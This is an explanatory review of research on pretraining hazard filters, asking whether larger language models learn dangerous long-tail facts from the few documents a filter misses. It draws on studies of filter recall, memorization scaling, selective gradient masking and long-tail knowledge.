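# Whether larger language models learn hazardous long-tail facts from fewer pretraining documents

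## What a hazard filter leaves in the training data, and how fact learning is measured

A large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge from a huge collection of writing, most of it from the web. A small part of that collection would help someone build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers can train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or block such requests while people use it. They can also remove the dangerous writing before training begins. Nobody can read billions of documents, so developers have to use an automatic filter, and every such filter misses some dangerous documents. A small model may learn nothing from the few that remain, and a developer who tests the filter on a small model may then conclude that it works. Researchers disagree about whether a much larger model trained on the same documents would learn the hazardous facts.

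### From documents to facts

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes as many as trillions of tokens. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how poor the prediction was. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. A model's size is its number of parameters.

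A language model learns a fact, such as the invented one that the ferry bell at Port Ansel sounds an F sharp, from training documents that state it. Each time the model trains on such a document, the update makes "F sharp" slightly more probable after words about the bell. Each of these occasions is an exposure, including repeats and paraphrases. Between exposures, the model trains on other subjects, and those updates change the same parameters and may undo the gain. A long-tail fact is one that very few training documents state. It adds so little to the average loss, which developers watch during training, that the average looks the same whether or not the model has learned it, so someone has to ask the model about the bell to find out.

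### How a hazard filter works

A hazard filter automatically removes documents or tokens judged hazardous before pretraining. The kind that takes the least compute searches for words on a list. A classifier takes more compute. It is usually a small language model, trained on labeled examples, that gives each document a score. The developer picks a threshold and discards everything that scores above it.

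Filter recall is the share of truly hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall but also removes more harmless text. Because hazardous documents are very rare on the web, the harmless documents removed soon outnumber the hazardous ones by thousands to one. At some point the developer stops lowering the threshold, and the hazardous documents that the filter still misses stay in the training data as leaked documents.

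Some leaks are unrelated to the threshold. A classifier trained on scientific papers may misjudge a lecture transcript or a forum post. Text in a language the filter handles badly can get through entirely. A long, otherwise harmless document may contain one hazardous paragraph, which is part of the motive for filtering individual tokens, as in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). People also disagree about where ordinary biology ends and hazardous biology begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review commissioned by governments, describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among its difficulties.

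### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full public account of a hazard filter. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens from about 410 million web documents. In a final stage called annealing, it then trained on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more academic text and question-and-answer material.

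The team built the keyword list from biology papers that the makers of a biothreat benchmark had marked as hazardous. The language model Llama 3.3 70B picked out technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, then reviewed its choices. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across hazardous and general biology papers were in the hazardous ones. That left 6,178 terms, including some as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". A document with two or more listed terms goes to the second step, a classifier that decides whether to discard it.

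The "strong filter" leaves out the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier to keep harmless documents in the annealing data, so it removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. Even when the team ran both steps on all the data, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

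On a labeled test set of 30,330 documents, the blocklist caught 98.21% of the hazardous ones, and 44.02% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. These commonly quoted figures describe the test set better than they describe the web. Of the 10,809 hazardous test documents, 9,782 were papers from the same collection that had supplied the keywords, or rewrites of such papers as lectures, exams and articles. The other 1,027 came from the web, but the team had sampled them from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss them. Including them raised recall from 98.02% to 98.21%. The test could not include a web page that explains a hazardous method in everyday words, with fewer than two listed terms.

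O'Brien and colleagues infer that the filter probably removes the vast majority of hazardous documents. They may well be right, but the 98% recall was measured on papers that resemble the ones behind the list, and recall on the open web could be a good deal lower. The precision figure may not carry over to the web either, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher proportion than in any web corpus.

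Removing so much text lowered general benchmark scores surprisingly little. The strongly filtered model scored 43.2% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, against 44.9% for the unfiltered model, and its average over four general benchmarks was half a point lower. The researchers say in their blog summary, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, that this moved them toward thinking that filters more often remove too little than too much.

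### What counts as having learned a fact

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word when given the beginning. Researchers often measure it because a computer can check it without judging meaning, but it is a poor guide to hazard. A model might complete a sentence from an old harbor survey about the Port Ansel bell and still fail when asked, in new words, what note the bell sounds. Another model might train on twenty differently worded accounts of the bell, recite none of them, and answer correctly. Fact accuracy measures how often a model gives the right answer when asked for the fact, which is closer to what a person with bad intentions would want from it.

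Measured accuracy also depends on the question format. A model that hasn't learned a fact will almost never guess the answer to an open question, where it has to produce the answer itself, but random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time. The model usually does better than that, because wrong options tend to be easy to rule out without knowing the fact.

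WMDP-Bio is a public benchmark of 1,273 four-option questions. They test fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so that researchers can publish results without publishing dangerous instructions. O'Brien and colleagues found that many of the questions can be answered from the options alone. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that received the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly. The team set those aside and called the remaining 868 the robust set.

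They also built a harder version, called cloze, in which the model receives the question without any options. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, corrects for length, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Chance is still 25%, so the question is not fully open, but the model can no longer compare the options. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form.

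| Questions | Number | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| Robust multiple-choice | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| Cloze | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% |

The filtered model does no better than chance on the cloze questions, but it stays almost ten points above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions. The reason is unclear. The model may know enough general biology, which the filter partly spares, to rule out an option or two. Hazardous documents that got past the filter may also have taught it just enough to recognize the right answer when it is listed. In a related case, an attack on the model's internal activations raised the multiple-choice scores but not the cloze scores, and O'Brien and colleagues lean toward guesswork as the explanation.

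A chance-level score also doesn't rule out that a model has learned a few hazardous facts. With 1,076 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. A model that had fully learned one fact in fifty from leaked documents and guessed the rest would score 26.5% on average, which is hard to distinguish from the 25% expected from guessing alone. This matters more for weapons knowledge than for an ordinary benchmark, because the few facts learned might be the important ones.

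A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filter therefore offers little protection when the model can search the web for the missing fact, although, as they point out, a person with such a search tool could use it without the model. The filter protects against knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

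All these models had the same 6.9 billion parameters. The team name the effect of scale as a matter for future work.

### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described a similar test at the AI company Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which a classifier had removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points), with no significant loss on the general tests.

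Anthropic's headline figure for this is a 33% relative reduction in the above-chance score. With chance set at 25%, the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above it, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Some of the remaining two thirds presumably comes from exploitable questions of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues set aside, and some may come from legitimate science or leaked documents. The published results do not separate these sources. They also describe the model's size only as "medium", so no one outside Anthropic can place the result on a curve of size against knowledge.

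Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for choosing a filter, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones and scored all but one of their detection methods on them. The exception was a simple search for listed names, which they had designed to catch only some of the harmful content. The best method used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written description of harmful content, and reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples reached 0.94, and the researchers ran it on the whole corpus because it was far cheaper to run. When they added the Claude-based method as a second step, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.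 If so, an excellent score on synthetic documents is weak evidence of how much hazardous text a filter leaves in a real corpus.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about the filters on the largest models. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the big companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. The clearest statement in that article comes from OpenAI, which wrote that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", for its 2025 open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI said it reused filters built for GPT-4o.

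OpenAI's 2026 documents are vaguer about filtering. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks. When it describes the training data in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the only aim it gives for filtering is to reduce personal information. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, OpenAI adds that it filtered the text for "quality and safety" and may use keyword rules and classifiers against illegal material. It also reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data.

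Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among its data cleaning methods but doesn't say what the classification looks for. The card also treats the underlying model as having capabilities relevant to the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic relies on classifiers to block such requests in use. Any filtering before training therefore did not make those classifiers unnecessary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. None of these passages gives a filter's recall or the size of the models on which the developer tested it.

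Makers of specialized biology models are more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights openly. Developers cannot take back released weights, so it matters a great deal whether the evidence for the filter still holds at the size of the released model.

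### Twenty documents per fact

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens that includes 100,000 hazardous documents. These documents state 100 facts, with 1,000 documents for each fact. A filter with 98% recall would remove 98,000 of the hazardous documents and leave 2,000, an average of 20 per fact.

If the average document is about 1,000 tokens long, slightly shorter than in the web data of *Deep Ignorance*, the corpus holds 10 billion documents and one in 100,000 is hazardous. A filter that discarded 8.42% of all documents, as the strong filter did, would remove more than 8,000 harmless documents for each hazardous one it caught. The leaked documents' token share, or fraction of all training tokens, would be about one in five million. In a single pass through the corpus, a given fact would appear on average once every 500 billion tokens, which is nearly as much text as the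 *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on in total.

The number of documents left also varies from fact to fact around the average of 20, because real filters do not miss documents at random. A fact that people usually explain in plain language, without any of the listed terms, could keep several hundred documents, and one that appears only in technical papers might keep none. If the misses were random, nearly every fact would keep between 10 and 30.

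The developer would like to know whether the filter is good enough before paying for the full model. Most developers can't afford to train a very large model twice, with and without the filter, to compare the results. The compute contract for the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs alone came to $476,000, and those models were small. So the developer trains a proxy model, a small model meant to predict how the filter will affect a much larger one. Suppose the proxy has one billion parameters and trains on the same filtered corpus. The developer asks it open questions about all 100 facts, and it answers none correctly. For a model of that size, 20 exposures were evidently too few. The exposure threshold is the number of exposures at which a model of a given size reaches a stated accuracy on a fact, and the proxy's threshold is above 20. Before training a model a thousand times larger on the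 same documents, the developer has to decide whether that model's threshold is also above 20.

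## The view that larger models need fewer documents per fact

Some researchers expect the larger model's exposure threshold to be well below the proxy's, so that 20 leaked documents could teach it a fact that the proxy didn't learn. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) make this argument most directly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They conclude that a filter must become more accurate as models grow to give the same protection, and they propose a different way of training for developers who can't build such a filter.

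### The argument

The first premise of this view is that hazardous documents will get through any filter a developer can afford. Labeling a whole corpus accurately costs too much, and cheaper filters miss content that takes context to recognize.

The second premise is that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. If so, the exposure threshold falls as model size rises. Shilov and colleagues assume this without testing it. As further support, they cite data-poisoning experiments in which the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behavior stayed roughly constant as models grew.

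Suppose N documents state a fact before filtering, the filter's recall is r, and the model's exposure threshold is T. The filter leaves N(1 − r) documents. The model stays below the stated accuracy only if that number is smaller than T, so recall has to exceed 1 − T/N. With N = 1,000, as in the earlier example, a proxy with a threshold of 50 requires recall above 95%, while a larger model with a threshold of 10 requires recall above 99%. A filter with 98% recall is therefore good enough for the proxy but not for the larger model. Recall might have to rise even if the threshold stayed at 50, because larger models usually train on larger corpora. With ten times as many hazardous documents, the filter would need recall above 99.5%.

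Rathi and Radford, who are more optimistic about filtering, accept part of this view. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they grant that sample-efficient models might learn from just a few missed examples, which makes good labels expensive.

For *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with and without its biology articles. The filtered models predicted biology text only as well as an unfiltered model would after less than 5% of the training compute. The researchers acknowledge that this result makes filtering look practical, but warn that a frontier model might learn from the few examples a filter misses. Their experiments do not show a filter failing because of model size, so the evidence for that warning has to come from elsewhere.

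### Larger models repeat more of their training text

The best-known evidence concerns verbatim memorization. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte dataset. They prompted each model with a training passage minus its last 50 tokens, and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly. Most passages in a corpus have few copies or none, so they sampled passages across a wide range of repetition, up to about 900 copies.

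On this sample, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the memorized share by 19 percentage points. This log-linear relationship fit the data almost perfectly (R² of 99.8%). The share also rose log-linearly with the number of copies and the length of the prompt.

A larger model might complete more passages because it predicts all text better. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different web collection. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the effect came from training on those particular passages. The team expected that models hundreds of times larger would memorize many passages repeated only a few times, which is close to the present worry about leaked documents.

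The 19-point figure is limited evidence about rare text. When Carlini and colleagues sampled passages at random, the memorized share rose only from 4% in the smallest model to 7% in the largest. At 19 points per tenfold increase in model size, it would have risen by about 32 points over the same range. Much of the growth in the main sample therefore probably came from passages with many copies, and the team found that models of these sizes rarely memorized text inserted only once. Memorization could rise steeply with size at 500 copies but hardly at all at 20, and only the increase at 20 copies would matter for a leak of 20 documents.

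*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) later confirmed the trend within model families. It tested 20 models of up to 32 billion parameters from six families, and in each family the memorized share rose close to log-linearly with size. Code and other highly structured text made up most of what many of the models memorized, but the share of ordinary prose grew with size, from 5.5% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to 8.6% in the 12-billion-parameter one. The larger models also memorized sequences made of less frequent tokens. Chen, Han and Miyao describe this as a lower frequency threshold, but it measures how common the tokens are, not how many documents state a fact.

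Model size predicts memorization much less well between families than within one. Chen, Han and Miyao found that memorization rates differed up to a hundredfold between families, largely because of the training data. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in OPT, a family trained on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did. A developer who trains a proxy on the same corpus as the full model may get a within-family comparison.

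Some of the sequences these studies count as memorized may just be common phrases. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) tested for this by checking whether a supposedly memorized ending was also likely after unrelated beginnings. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, this was true of between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would count as memorized. The GPT-2 comparison largely protects Carlini and colleagues' main result from this objection, but raw memorization rates from other model families may greatly overstate how much a model learned from particular documents.

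### Larger models answer more questions about rare facts

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, came closer to answering the developer's question by measuring fact accuracy. They trained small and medium versions of four architectures, eight models in all, on the same text, about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. GPT-2 and LLaMA are transformers, the standard design for language models, while xLSTM and Mamba2 use alternative designs.

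For each fact, the team wrote one statement per possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Berlin", and treated the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. They estimated how often a fact appeared in the training text by counting the sentences that named both its subject and its object. Some of those sentences don't state the fact, so the counts are approximate.

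| Architecture | Parameters, small and medium | Accuracy, facts with fewer than 1,024 sentences | Accuracy, facts with 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209M, 355M | 26.2%, 28.6% | 83.4%, 87.5% |
| LLaMA | 208M, 360M | 29.1%, 32.7% | 88.7%, 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 247M, 406M | 26.4%, 29.0% | 79.4%, 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 172M, 432M | 26.8%, 30.5% | 82.2%, 81.4% |

On facts that appear in fewer than 1,024 sentences, every medium model did better than the small model of the same architecture, by 2.4 to 3.7 points. On the most frequent facts, two architectures improved with size and two got worse. The lower band is very broad, but when Christoph and colleagues divided the facts more finely, they found the larger models' advantage among facts with up to 128 sentences. This is the pattern one would expect if size mainly helps with rare facts.

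Architecture mattered about as much as size in this narrow range. The small LLaMA model, with 208 million parameters, correctly answered slightly more questions about the less frequent facts than the xLSTM model with 406 million. A proxy with a different architecture from the full model could therefore mislead a developer even if they knew the effect of size exactly.

The team also fitted a curve to each model's answers. With x as the number of sentences, the predicted accuracy is

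F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where a larger α means that accuracy rises faster with repetition. For LLaMA, α was 0.103 in the small model and 0.120 in the medium one. Setting F(x) to 50% gives an exposure threshold of about 240 sentences for the small model and 110 for the medium one. On these curves, a 1.7-fold increase in parameters cut the threshold by more than half.

The two models differ much less in accuracy. The same curves give the small model 36% and the medium model 39% at 20 sentences, and 18% and 19% at a single sentence. Accuracy rises so slowly with repetition that a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a large fall in the threshold. If α kept rising by the same amount with each 1.7-fold increase in size, a model a thousand times larger than the small one would be right about two thirds of the time at 20 sentences. Two sizes are far too few to justify that extrapolation, and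 Christoph and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues above a billion parameters. The extrapolation does show how much accuracy could change between a proxy and a full model without any sudden jump.

The curves also depend on an assumption that favors this view. The team used the same value, 0.88, for all models, which fixes accuracy at 12% for facts that no sentence mentions. But a larger model may be better at guessing an answer from related knowledge, for example by inferring someone's nationality from their name, in which case its better guessing would appear in the fit as faster learning.

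### From memorization to usable knowledge

None of these studies controlled which facts appeared 20 times and which appeared 500 times, so frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being easier to guess. Experiments that insert chosen texts a set number of times avoid this problem, and so far they also suggest that larger models need fewer exposures. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 8 billion parameters memorized inserted texts after fewer repetitions than one with 1 billion. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also found that larger models needed fewer presentations. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), smaller models stopped improving on rare inserted tasks while larger ones continued to learn. Larger models may also forget less between exposures. These results support the second premise,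 although larger size may not reduce the repetitions needed to answer a question as much as it reduces those needed to repeat a passage.

Verbatim tests can understate what a model has learned. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply personal details when asked. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies when given only a person's name. A model might likewise learn a method better from twenty differently worded leaked documents than from twenty copies of one document.

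The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have stored a fact that is hard to retrieve. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was more accurate when an entity appeared more often in the training data, and also when the particular name used in the question appeared more often. If the leaked documents about the Port Ansel bell all call it "Old Margery", a model might answer correctly under that name and fail when asked about the ferry bell. A person with bad intentions might not know which name to use, and neither might a developer testing the model, who could wrongly conclude that the model hasn't learned the fact.

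### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking as an alternative to filtering. It leaves the hazardous documents in the training data and tries to control where the model stores what it learns from them. A gradient specifies how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss on a given text. Before training, the developer reserves a small set of parameters for the hazardous subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, these were the parameters of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

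The method treats training text in three ways, depending on its label:

- On text that a classifier confidently labels hazardous, the procedure computes the gradient as usual but then sets it to zero for all parameters outside the reserved set. Only the reserved parameters change.
- On text confidently labeled harmless, the procedure switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
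- On everything else, including hazardous documents the classifier missed, the whole model trains normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the hazardous knowledge.

Missed documents can still change the rest of the model, so it is not obvious that this method should work better than filtering. It might do so through an effect called absorption. Once the labeled documents have made the reserved parameters good at the hazardous subject, a missed document on that subject should mostly adjust those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and found partial support for this. Unlabeled text on the subject to be removed changed the reserved parameters much more than other text did. But it changed the remaining parameters almost as much as ordinary text did, so the size of the adjustments can't fully explain the method's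 success. The researchers suspect that the direction of the adjustments also matters.

To test the method under controlled conditions, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the hazardous subject. This let them hide any share of the Spanish labels and measure how much Spanish the model still knew after they removed the reserved parameters. Their measure, leakage, is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match the masked model's loss on Spanish text, divided by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens in that model's training data. They find the first number by training ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish.

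In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. The model with 64 million parameters ended up knowing as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was about 0.007, and it stayed below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Leakage fell as model size increased across four models from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

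The cause of that fall is uncertain. The larger models trained on more text, including more labeled Spanish, which may have given absorption more time to develop. They did not have a greater share of their parameters reserved, because the number of reserved heads and hidden units was the same at every size.

Plain filtering has a leakage of 1 at every model size by definition. A filtered model trains in the ordinary way on whatever the filter missed, so it is the same as the ordinary model used for comparison. It would score 1 whether it learned a great deal from the missed tokens or almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues contrast this constant score with the falling leakage of their own masking method. This fall is a good sign for masking, but it is not evidence that filtering gets worse as models grow.

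In the Wikipedia experiment, masking made general learning about 5% less compute-efficient but removed slightly more biology than filtering did. The largest model in that experiment was tiny by current standards, and biology made up 3.7% of its training tokens, a far larger share than weapons-related text would have in a web corpus.

A related method has since worked on a somewhat larger model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added removable modules to a model with 800 million parameters and trained it with half the labels missing. On the subjects to be removed, the filtered model had the same loss as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model had the same loss as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through. Filtering did badly because it treated all the unlabeled text as harmless, much as a filter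 with 50% recall would.

The missing labels in that test may have been easier to handle than a real filter's mistakes, because a real filter does not miss documents at random. Absorption might work less well for the documents the filter misses, because they resemble the labeled examples less. Roland and colleagues list this kind of labeling error as a question for future research, and say that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

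## The view that the rarest facts stay unlearned at any practical size

A larger model may need fewer documents to learn a fact and still need more than a leak supplies. For example, if a thousandfold increase in parameters lowered the number of documents needed from 500 to 100, larger models would be more sample-efficient, but 20 leaked documents would still be too few.

The argument for this view is that accuracy grows too slowly with model size. Accuracy on factual questions often rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, so each further gain of a few points requires multiplying the parameters. For the rarest facts the line is nearly flat, and developers can multiply parameters by ten or a hundred but not by a million. On this view, no model that anyone is likely to build will learn a fact from a handful of documents, so a filter that leaves only a handful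 is good enough for all of them.

The researchers who gathered this evidence wanted models to answer more general-knowledge questions about obscure people and places, and they were disappointed that larger size helped so little. Applying their results to leaked hazardous documents is an inference, and it changes what counts as a low score. Knowing 15 of the 100 hazardous facts in the earlier example could make a model dangerous, even though answering 15% of obscure trivia questions would make it a poor reference work.

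### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of training documents about it. They counted these documents automatically using an entity linker, a program that gives each known person, place or thing mentioned in a text a standard label. They ran it on the training corpus, the questions and the answers, then counted a document as relevant if it contained both the answer and the entity named in the question. For example, suppose the question is who cast the ferry bell at Port Ansel, and the answer is Ada Renwick. The linker gives "Renwick" and "Ada Renwick" the same label, and the relevant documents are those that mention both her and the bell. If a question named several entities, the team used the one that appeared most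 often alongside the answer.

The questions came from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the models had to answer from memory after seeing four worked examples. One model family, BLOOM, ranged from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

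Human annotators, who could read a background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts are probably not harder in themselves. The team also counted documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, these counts no longer predicted accuracy, which suggests that the two entities have to appear together.

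To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 web corpus. They sampled 100 questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% or so of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had had only a few, and the deletion made little difference. At that size, the first model had evidently learned very little from a few documents. The team retrained at only one size, so the test doesn't show whether a larger model would have learned more from the same documents.

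The most quoted result in "Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" is an extrapolation. The paper plots BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. A straight line fits very well (R² of 0.98), and extending it to the accuracy of human annotators gives a model of more than 10^18 parameters, about six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, and the required size varies between datasets and model families, but all the estimates are impractically large.

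The size is so large partly because the target was human accuracy. On the same line, rare-fact accuracy improves steadily with size, and Kandpal and colleagues themselves describe larger models as much better at long-tail questions. A developer worried about leaked documents would want to know the size at which accuracy reaches 10% or 20%, which is much smaller.

### Popularity and storage

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about size in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people write about each one. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 model davinci-003 scored 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was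 on questions about popular entities. The team concluded that increasing size lowers the popularity a fact needs for a model to learn it, but is "not projected to move the threshold far into the long tail" at practical sizes.

Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often infer a country from a name or pick the most common answer to a question about color. If guesses made up much of the 15%, the smaller models knew fewer of these facts than they answered correctly, and a four-point increase could be a large relative gain in knowledge.

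In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how many facts a model can hold by training small models only on facts, mostly from a table of company records. They counted a set of facts as within a model's capacity if the model learned at least 95% of them. Capacity rose in proportion to model size. It also rose with the number of epochs, or passes through the data, but leveled off at about 1,000 epochs. From a similar linear relationship for Wikidata, a public database, they estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters and 100 epochs to memorize all of the database's roughly 15 billion facts.

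Models with 1,000 billion parameters now exist, but developers do not normally train them on the same text 100 times. The estimate also concerns a different problem from a leak. It works out at about 67 parameters per fact, so 100 hazardous facts would take up less than 7,000 parameters, and a large model has room for them. But the facts may not appear often enough in training for the model to store them. Lu and colleagues have a more relevant result on this point. With fewer than about 35 epochs, their models accurately memorized almost nothing, and 20 exposures would fall short of that. However, their largest model had half a billion parameters, and they varied the number of epochs at a fixed model size, so the result cannot show whether a model a thousand times larger would need only 10 epochs.

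### What recent models answer without search

These forecasts date from 2022 to 2024, and models have since become much better at obscure questions. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a test from web documents that a standard quality filter would discard, expecting models to have had little exposure to the facts in them. They looked for facts on which two documents disagree, such as a date that differs by a day, and kept 1,094 questions with more than one verified answer. A response fails if it contains no verified answer or includes a wrong one. The models had no search tool. These are the results for the Qwen3.5 family:

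| Parameters | Gave both accounts | Gave one account | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |
| 4B | 9.7% | 39.0% | 51.3% |
| 9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| 27B | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% |
| 35B | 21.0% | 55.9% | 23.0% |
| 122B | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% |
| 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |

The best models across all families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K3, failed on only 2% to 3% of the questions. Testing only the 2-billion-parameter model would have badly misled a developer about the largest one.

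Many of these facts are less rare than their source documents suggest. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia confirmed each of its answers, and one question asks for the birth date of a Nobel Peace Prize winner. The less common of a question's two accounts is a better test of the far tail. The strongest model gave both accounts on only 52% of the questions, and models did better when more documents supported the less common one. But models had learned some of the accounts they omitted. Turning on reasoning, which adds nothing to the parameters, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points.

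Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, for each one, gave the model the article's text up to where the fact appears. If the model could usually supply the fact, they counted it as stored. They then asked about each fact in four ways, without the article, and counted a fact as known only if the model could usually answer all four. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts stored rose from 15% at 1 billion parameters to 77% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98%.

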